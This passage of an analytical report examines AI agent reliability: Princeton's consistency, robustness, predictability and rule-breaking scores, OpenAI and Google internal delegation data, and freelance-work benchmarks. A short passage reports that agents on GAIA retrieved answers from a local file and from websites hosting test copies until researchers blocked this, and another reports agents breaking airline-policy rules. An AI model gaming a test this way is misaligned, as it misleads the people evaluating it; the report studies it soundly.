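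| Robustness | It does about as well when conditions change | US aviation rules require sensor tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor can fail | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
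| Safety | Its failures do limited damage | US aviation guidance aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours | Rule-keeping, severity of violations |

A car-safety standard comes closest to describing the problem with AI. It covers accidents caused by a sensor's limits, even though every part works as designed. An agent that misreads an unusual request fails in much the same way.

### The metrics

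For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of successful runs, *p*. The task's score is

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent solves on half of its runs scores 0. If the agent solves it on 80% of runs, the score is 0.6², or 0.36, and if it solves it every time, the score is 1. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, because 2 × 0 − 1 is −1, and its square is 1. This is deliberate, because the metric is meant to measure steadiness separately from skill.

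The first version of the paper measured outcome consistency with a formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that solved a task on four of five runs scored the same as one that solved it on three. In March 2026, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for customer-service tasks showed outcome consistency between 0.31 and 0.77. These scores were in effect the share of tasks on which an agent got the same result every time. Four readers independently reported the mistake. The corrected scores are generally higher, so comparing them with the old ones would wrongly suggest that agents had improved.

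The new formula measures only the runs that took place, so with few runs it makes erratic agents look steadier than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score 0. With three runs per task it would average 0.33, because all three runs would succeed or all three would fail a quarter of the time.

Two further metrics compare the steps an agent takes on different runs, one by the mix of action types and the other by their order. The last consistency metric measures how much cost, time and similar resources vary between runs. These metrics matter to an auditor or a finance department, but less to someone who only wants a correct result. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variation in the steps can be useful, and suggest leaving out the two metrics on steps when it is.

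Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The predictability scores use the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration compares these ratings with how often the agent was right. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines both qualities by averaging the squared difference between confidence and result, and the researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

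The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. It excludes safety, which Rabanser and colleagues treat as a separate condition that an agent must meet whatever its other scores. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations in 4%. Averaging that 0.99 with the other scores would raise the dangerous agent's overall score.

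### Which tasks and models they used

The agents attempted two sets of tasks. The first was a 165-question portion of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was drawn from the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k. An outside team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks changed the results noticeably. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident.

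The protocol calls for five runs of each task under normal conditions. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, they changed the format of dates and the names of data fields, or made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%. GPT-4o also read the records of the agents' work and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

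Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, describes several repairs to the GAIA setup. Agents had been able to find correct answers in a file on their own system, and some had looked them up on websites that host copies of the test. The researchers blocked both. They also added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel file, regardless of the models' ability.

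The newest models in the study are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released between February and May 2026. The tracker still listed the same 15 models in late November, and the researchers said they hadn't yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The study also lacks later models that Anthropic lists in its comparisons, including Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would have roughly tripled between May and November, so the results describe agents well behind the best available at the end of the year.

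### How much the overall score rose

Average reliability across both tests rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku (released March 2024) to 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). None of the four models from 2026 scored higher, although three were more accurate. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

This table compares older and newer models from the same families. The Google figures are from Princeton's *Provider* page for the company.

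| Model and test | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
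| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than a chart of the raw scores suggests, because most of the reliability scale is unused. Even Claude 3 Haiku, which completed only 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.69 for reliability. Between that model and Claude Opus 4.5, the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by 58%, while the failure rate fell by 70%.

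Reliability also varies with the type of task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall reliability was 0.89 on the customer service tasks in τ-bench but 0.79 on GAIA, where the range of possible actions is much wider. An employer who tested it only on customer service would overestimate how reliably it handles open-ended research.

### Steady failures look like reliability

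The two tests also differ in consistency. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows outcome consistency scores of 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. A score of 0.60 means GPT-5.5's result changed between runs on at least four tasks in ten. Its resource use also varied, typically by about half of the average for a task.

Claude 3 Haiku also scored 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though it was right only 12.9% of the time. It was consistent because it nearly always failed. A chart of outcome consistency over time would therefore show no progress between Claude 3 Haiku and a model that answers four questions in five correctly.

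The τ-bench results can be used to estimate how many tasks an agent always passes and how many it always fails. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. The paper describes five runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts would round to 79.5%. With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 1/9 if the outcomes are mixed, so the average score can be used to work out how many tasks had mixed results. Accuracy then narrows down how many of the remaining tasks succeeded in every run.

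| Model | Outcome consistency | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 0.76 | 1 to 3 tasks | 7 tasks | 16 to 18 tasks |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 0.79 | 12 or 13 tasks | 6 tasks | 7 or 8 tasks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 0.83 | 18 or 19 tasks | 5 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 0.86 | 19 tasks | 4 tasks | 3 tasks |

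The calculation for the oldest model uses Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the one for GPT-5.2 uses Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, outcome consistency rose by only 0.03, which is the effect of a single task. It barely reflects the rise of about half in the number of tasks the agent solved on every run, which is a large improvement for a business deciding which requests to hand over.

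The table also supports the authors' concern. Newer models consistently solved many tasks that older models consistently failed, but the number of tasks with inconsistent results fell only from seven to four or five. GPT-5.5 still failed at least one attempt on about one in five of the tasks it could solve.

These agents varied even though the researchers had tried to remove one source of randomness. Language models normally choose each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but small numerical differences on shared servers still changed some results. Models that reason before they answer don't offer this setting, so their scores include variation that the other models' scores mostly exclude. Agents built on the other models may be less consistent at ordinary settings than these results suggest.

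Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its choice of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Given Claude 3 Haiku's score on GAIA, part of the reason may be that smaller models fail more consistently.

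### Rephrased requests and broken tools

Rewording a request still affects many agents. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 86% of its normal accuracy, falling from about 76% to 66%, when GPT-4o rewrote the questions in a casual style. Claude Opus 4.5 kept 77%, but its successor Opus 4.7 kept 96%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 kept 87% and GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy. Newer models are therefore generally less sensitive to wording, but not in every case.

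Some of the remaining loss could come from the rewriting. GAIA compares each answer with an exact reference, so if a rewritten question drops a small detail, a good answer can be marked wrong. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the information, but the only filters the paper describes remove formatting errors and very short texts.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that wording matters more on GAIA because an agent that misunderstands a task can end up running a different web search. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so it often makes the same booking even when it slightly misreads the request. If this explanation is right, businesses could make their agents more dependable by restricting what the agents can do, without waiting for a better model.

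Nearly all agents coped well with tool faults, but this test was easier than the 20% fault rate implies. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. About a tenth of the faults remain after these retries, so an agent would see a failure in roughly 2% of its calls. The near-perfect scores are evidence that agents can handle an occasional error message, but little evidence of how they would handle a long outage, such as a database being down for an hour.

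The changes to data formats were also mild, such as writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test larger disruptions, such as a company moving its records to a new system.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

If an agent could identify its own failures, a person could check only those. Princeton's results show some progress towards this, but it is uneven and partly due to higher accuracy.

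An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its predictability score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even though its confidence still doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. A fairer comparison is with an agent that always reports its average success rate, *a*, which would score 1 − *a*(1 − *a*). The last column of the table shows this score for each model's accuracy on GAIA.

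| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Predictability | Score for always stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.3% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

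Only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did better than the constant answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash's predictability was almost the same as its accuracy, as expected from an agent that nearly always reports full confidence. Its discrimination was close to guessing, and well below the 0.77 of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model.

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's discrimination was 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. But its score of 0.84 was no better than it would have got by stating its average accuracy, 79.5%, as its confidence on every task. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether agents would have been more accurate if they had set aside the tasks they were least sure about. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than if they had set tasks aside at random, and their gains were modest.

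The researchers asked agents for their confidence because ordinary customers have no access to a model's internal workings. The results therefore show how well agents judge their own work when asked. An employer might find more of the failures with other methods, such as having a second model review the work.

### Breaking fewer rules

Agents improved most clearly at following rules. In the airline tasks, an agent must verify the customer's identity, charge the right amounts and refuse changes that the policy forbids. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

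For GPT-5.5, 6% is five runs out of 78. Their average severity was 0.6 on a scale whose only values are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so at least one must have scored 1. A company that handles thousands of requests a day couldn't leave an agent unsupervised if it seriously broke a rule in about one of every 78 conversations. A test of this size also couldn't show that an agent was safe enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand ends in a serious violation, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without any.

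Identifying violations also depended on the judgment of GPT-4o, a 2024 model weaker than many of the agents it assessed. It may have missed subtle violations or flagged harmless actions. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to have people check the results.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

The Princeton team says its dimensions of reliability are independent of capability, so better models won't automatically be more reliable. One objection is that a perfect agent needs no separate test of consistency. The team compares this to an argument about fairness in machine learning, that a classifier that never makes a mistake treats every group equally. Both arguments hold only for perfect systems, and the team expects agents to stay well short of perfect for the foreseeable future because researchers keep writing harder tests.

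Princeton's data show a closer connection between accuracy and reliability than the researchers suggest. Across the 15 models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Its correlation with predictability is 0.93, which is unsurprising because a very confident agent's predictability score equals its accuracy. Its correlation with consistency is weaker, at 0.54.

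High accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be, because the outcomes of an agent that nearly always succeeds can't vary much. Outcome consistency can't fall below (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is accuracy. At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so equally accurate agents can still differ widely in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

Still, agents with similar accuracy can differ in ways that matter when choosing between them. GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the τ-bench tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 59.0%. When tools failed, GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 22%. Discrimination is the best evidence for the paper's argument, because on GAIA it got worse in some models even as their accuracy rose.

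The objection therefore mostly holds for the overall score, but not for some of its parts. A better model will usually score higher, but it won't necessarily be better at recognising its own failures, the skill that would let people check less of its work.

The study's limited scope is a stronger reason for caution. Agents had at most ten minutes for a GAIA task and five for a τ-bench task, so the results don't cover the day-long jobs in METR's forecasts. With 26 airline tasks, a difference of one or two tasks between models may be due to chance. Each test used one scaffold, and the researchers haven't yet tried products such as Claude Code, which might recover from errors better. The equal weights are also a choice, and a user who doesn't care about the order of an agent's actions could reasonably rank the models differently.

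### What a transition would look like in these scores

Accuracy alone can raise the overall score, so a higher score wouldn't be enough to show that agents had become reliable. It would be more convincing if agents succeeded every time on almost every task they can solve. On τ-bench, the number of tasks with mixed results would have to fall from four or five to zero, and stay near zero on a much larger set of tasks. Rephrasing would also have to make no measurable difference on open-ended work, and agents would have to go thousands of runs without a serious violation.

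A sudden change would require several of these measures to improve much more than accuracy within one generation of models. GPT-5.5 doesn't meet that condition. Compared with GPT-5.2, it was better at handling rephrased requests and judging its own work, but it had only one fewer task with mixed results and broke rules about as often.

Better self-assessment could bring the change soonest, because it doesn't require agents to stop failing. If an agent completed 80% of its tasks and reliably flagged the other 20%, it could work unattended on the 80% while a person handled the flagged tasks. Researchers could test for this by ranking an agent's tasks from most to least confident, using its stated confidence, and measuring what share it can take on before its failure rate exceeds 1%. If that share rose from almost none to more than half, many employers could stop checking most of the work, even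 if the agent's average success rate had barely changed.

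## Research tasks delegated to agents inside OpenAI and Google

METR and the Princeton researchers choose their tasks in advance and know what a correct result looks like. The tasks that people give agents at work are vaguer and seldom have a known correct result. In 2026 OpenAI published two reports on how agents handled such work in its own research organisation, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November.

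Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress for seven months, but agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups.

### How OpenAI counted successes

The tasks come from researchers' everyday use of coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and omitted graph points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

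This method is less exact than METR's. OpenAI estimated the human times, so some tasks may be in the wrong group. Excluding tasks with no clear outcome could also skew the success rate. If they made up a fifth of all tasks and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

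A researcher may step in because they left something out of the instructions or changed their mind, so the agent wouldn't necessarily have failed without them. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If that was still true in October under the new method, agents completed more than 70% of these tasks when they could get help, twice their rate without it.

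Success also varied with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring may still be riskier to leave to an agent, because a missed fault can waste days of expensive computing, while bad serving code may fail a test before anyone uses it.

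Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' research judgment and complained about careless, low-quality "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A classifier could count such work as a success if the code runs, even if a researcher has to rewrite it. The interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in coming up with ideas.

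Despite these failures, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October, although a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the increase. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells agents. Their answer still makes sense, because someone who starts four tasks and gets two good results can save a lot of time if they can quickly tell which two are good. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

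Agents seem especially useful for tasks where failure is obvious. OpenAI's staff reported that agents were excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels. One team stopped holding its sessions for helping colleagues fix experiments. A researcher can usually see whether a broken experiment now runs, so an agent can replace a colleague's help even if it is sometimes wrong.

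### What OpenAI meant by a "research intern"

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met a goal it set in autumn 2025, to have an "automated research intern" within a year. It defined this as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

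The definition of a research intern sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that completed only one in five three-day tasks could meet it. The definition covers only well-defined tasks, and it allows human direction, which can include correcting the agent as it works. A METR-style curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures gives an unaided success rate of about 17% on tasks of 24 working hours. This extrapolates well beyond the tasks in the data, but it shows that agents could qualify as research interns and still fail at most multi-day tasks when left alone.

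The word "intern" suits such a system because a supervisor expects to explain an intern's task carefully and check the work. OpenAI acknowledged that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks. The announcement is evidence that agents could do a wider range of research work, but better evidence of reliability would be researchers intervening less often on tasks of the same difficulty.

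### Google's assessment

Google was more cautious about its own agents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. These findings don't measure reliability, because research can be slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Still, research as a whole would probably speed up noticeably if agents could work dependably for days without help.

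Naam took Google's internal success rates from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a short public document about how Google built and tested the model. The card was last updated on 13 October, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. In Naam's comparison, the 80% horizon of agents is about nine minutes at Google and about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Because the two results are similar, a peculiarity of OpenAI's classifier is less likely to explain them, although the companies may have defined tasks or success differently.

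### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam published his comparison on 21 November. He argued that benchmarks, and the forecasts that use them, greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that agents can complete. The internal horizons also grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Naam called METR and the AI Futures Project honest and competent, and said they had made projections because data on real work didn't yet exist.

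The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score. METR had not measured them. To make this kind of projection, an analyst works out how ECI scores relate to METR horizons for models that have both, then uses that relationship to estimate a newer model's horizon from its ECI score.

The table gives Naam's ratios at 80% success. The horizons in brackets follow from these ratios if Naam used the same internal figures throughout.

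| Compared with the company's internal horizon | OpenAI (about 12 minutes) | Google (about 9 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark projection for the same models | 33 times (6.6 hours) | 41 times (6.2 hours) |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times (22 hours) | 114 times (17 hours) |
| Benchmark projection for the best models on 1 September | 133 times (26.7 hours) | 177 times (26.7 hours) |

The top row is the fairest comparison, because both sides are about the same models. The bottom row compares agents at OpenAI and Google with the best models from any company, which makes the gap about four times larger.

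OpenAI's published success rates support an internal time horizon about as long as Naam gives. The next table gives the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to the March and October rates. The fit treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
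| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents completed half-day tasks much more often but were barely more reliable on short ones. But the fitted 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in the data because they are much shorter than the tasks measured. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, almost double its March length.

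Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones, which is another reason to be careful with such short horizons. If the same is true of work at OpenAI, a slightly better agent could have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes instead of 12, which would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to 13.

The gap looks less extreme, and is easier to interpret, as a difference in success rates than as a 33-fold difference in task length. In its November update, METR estimated the 50% horizon of the best models at about a working week. If their success rates fall with task length as those of earlier models did, they would complete 83% to 90% of well-specified tasks of two to four hours. Agents at OpenAI completed 46%. OpenAI's agents therefore failed three to five times as often as METR's results suggest, which is a serious difference for anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised.

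### How far the objections explain the gap

Naam answers three objections in the post: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks might be impossible.

The projection from the ECI is uncertain because a small error in the relationship between scores and horizons can change the projected horizon a lot. But the gap remains without the ECI. METR's 50% horizon of about a week implies an 80% horizon of roughly four to seven hours, again using the slopes of earlier models. That is 19 to 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, a range that includes Naam's 33. A 2.3-fold error in METR's human times, which ErnestScribbler considered, would still leave a 14-fold gap.

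Naam attributes the difference mainly to the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Tests that a program can score favour tidy problems with clear answers, so a different index made from similar tests would have the same weakness. Naam credits METR with recognising this and trying to fix it, most recently in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the bottom row of Naam's table, but not the comparison for matched models. To do as well on real work as the benchmarks suggest OpenAI's agents should, Anthropic's agents would need an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would be a lead of about 18 months.

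The available evidence from Anthropic can't rule out a smaller lead. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all research work, so it doesn't show how often Claude fails at the tasks people give it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before comes from well-defined benchmark tasks, so it has the same limitation as the other benchmarks in the dispute.

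Naam responds that Anthropic should publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls it irresponsible that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies regularly publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Success rates on delegated tasks, reported with the number of interventions, would be among the most useful indicators.

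Impossible tasks could affect the comparison much more. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its tests, but researchers can easily delegate something nobody could complete, such as reproducing a fluke result or analysing data that no longer exists. A dependable agent would report the problem, but a classifier might still record a failure. The table shows how OpenAI's October figures would change if a given share of tasks were impossible. It uses the same fitted curve for the remaining tasks and compares the result with the 6.6 hours projected from benchmarks.

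| Share of tasks that were impossible | 80% horizon on the other tasks | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 24 times |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 15 times |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 9 times |
| 30% | 1 hour 18 minutes | 5 times |
| 50% | 4 hours 29 minutes | 1.5 times |

A moderate share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap. Impossible tasks could explain nearly all of it only if they made up half of what researchers delegated, which is hard to believe given how much researchers value their agents.

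Another part of the gap may come from differences in the experience of the people used for comparison. METR times newcomers to a project, who in its own example take six times as long as an engineer who knows it. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, adjusting for a sixfold difference would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to between five and six. If a fifth of tasks were also impossible, the ratio would fall to about two.

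These adjustments are guesses, but they show that the benchmark results could be accurate for what they measure and still be a poor guide to delegation. An employer's tasks include impossible requests, and the alternative to an agent is often an employee who already knows the project. Naam has good reason to argue that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task they can delegate.

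Naam has a weaker case against the forecasts of how fast AI will improve. Since August the AI Futures Project has relied more on coding uplift than on horizons, and uplift can increase while agents still need supervision. METR and the AI Futures Project don't appear to have answered Naam publicly by early December. METR published its November update the day before Naam's post, so the update isn't a reply.

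### How delegation changes the success rate

OpenAI also cautioned, according to EconoTimes, that the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't reflect only improvement in the agents, because researchers choose what to delegate and their choices change as they get to know the agents. This affects the growth in OpenAI's figures more than their level.

Better choices about which tasks to delegate could in principle produce the whole increase in the success rate. Suppose agents complete half of routine tasks and a tenth of difficult ones, and never improve. If 30% of the tasks researchers delegate at first are routine, the overall success rate is 22%. Once researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 90%, the success rate rises to 46%.

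Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could also hide real progress. If agents' success rate rose from 50% to 70% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones, researchers might trust them with harder work. If routine tasks then fell from 80% to 30% of the total, the overall success rate would stay at 42%.

Some evidence suggests that people have been delegating harder work. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks more often. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex users outside the company as well, and found that the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Part of that rise could reflect heavier use, since someone who makes more requests is more likely to include a long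 one.

OpenAI reports success rates separately for each range of task lengths, so a move towards longer tasks wouldn't by itself lower them. They would fall only if tasks of the same length became harder, for example because researchers gave vaguer instructions or chose less familiar problems. That may well have happened, and it could explain why the fitted 80% horizon hardly grew. But researchers were also learning which tasks suited agents, and this would have raised the success rates. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

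### What a fixed set of tasks would show

OpenAI could separate these effects by testing each new agent on the same tasks. For example, it could save 200 tasks that researchers delegated in March, with the original instructions, code and data, and have each new agent attempt every task five times without help. Any rise in success would then come from the agents, since the researchers' choices would no longer vary. Researchers who know the projects could also attempt a sample of the tasks, to replace some estimated times with measured ones and identify tasks that nobody can complete.

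Repeated attempts would also show whether the agents were steady or erratic. With an average success rate of 46%, the share of tasks completed on all five attempts could range from 2% for an erratic agent to 46% for a steady one. If this share rose sharply from one generation of agents to the next while the average rose much less, that would be good evidence of the change that readers took *AI 2027* to assume.

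Agents that succeeded consistently on such a set would have shown reliability only on work that researchers had already thought worth delegating. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote in OpenAI's September data, so a set drawn from the same records would contain little of it. The tasks would also go out of date, and later models might have trained on code that contains the researchers' own solutions.

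Because a set of tasks becomes outdated, OpenAI could save a new one every few months and run both old and new agents on each set. If the March agent did worse on October's tasks than on March's, that would mean researchers had started to delegate harder work. The difference between the March and October agents' results on the same tasks would show how much the agents had improved.

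## Freelance projects and office work judged by professional standards

The Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid freelance work, gives every agent the same 240 projects, so its scores can't rise just because people have learned which work to delegate, as results at OpenAI might. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the share of projects on which the best agent matched a professional rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Yet when the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own office work that November, none completed any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

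### How the freelance test works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) got most of their projects from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers there and bought samples of their past work, along with the brief and files someone else would need to do the same job. They kept 207 of these projects after removing unsuitable ones, and found or commissioned another 33 to cover rarer kinds of work.

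The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200, though some projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. None of them involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such tests wouldn't mean agents could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

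Three trained graders compare each piece of the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. The agent's work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

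Graders in the first study agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because nearly all the work was unacceptable, and two graders who each passed a random 3% of results would also agree about 94% of the time. When agents succeed on 41% of projects, random grading would produce agreement only about half the time, so a new agreement figure would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex. They rechecked every result that passed, which makes the early scores less likely to be too high.

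### From six accepted projects to 99

| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted | Score | Who ran or published the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety and Scale |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety, graded by Scale Labs |
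| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | Published by Anthropic |

The middle two scores come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that created the index with the data company Scale AI. The last comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the latest jump is largely one model's lead over the rest. The project counts are the scores multiplied by 240. All the published scores match whole numbers of projects, which suggests that each agent attempted each project once.

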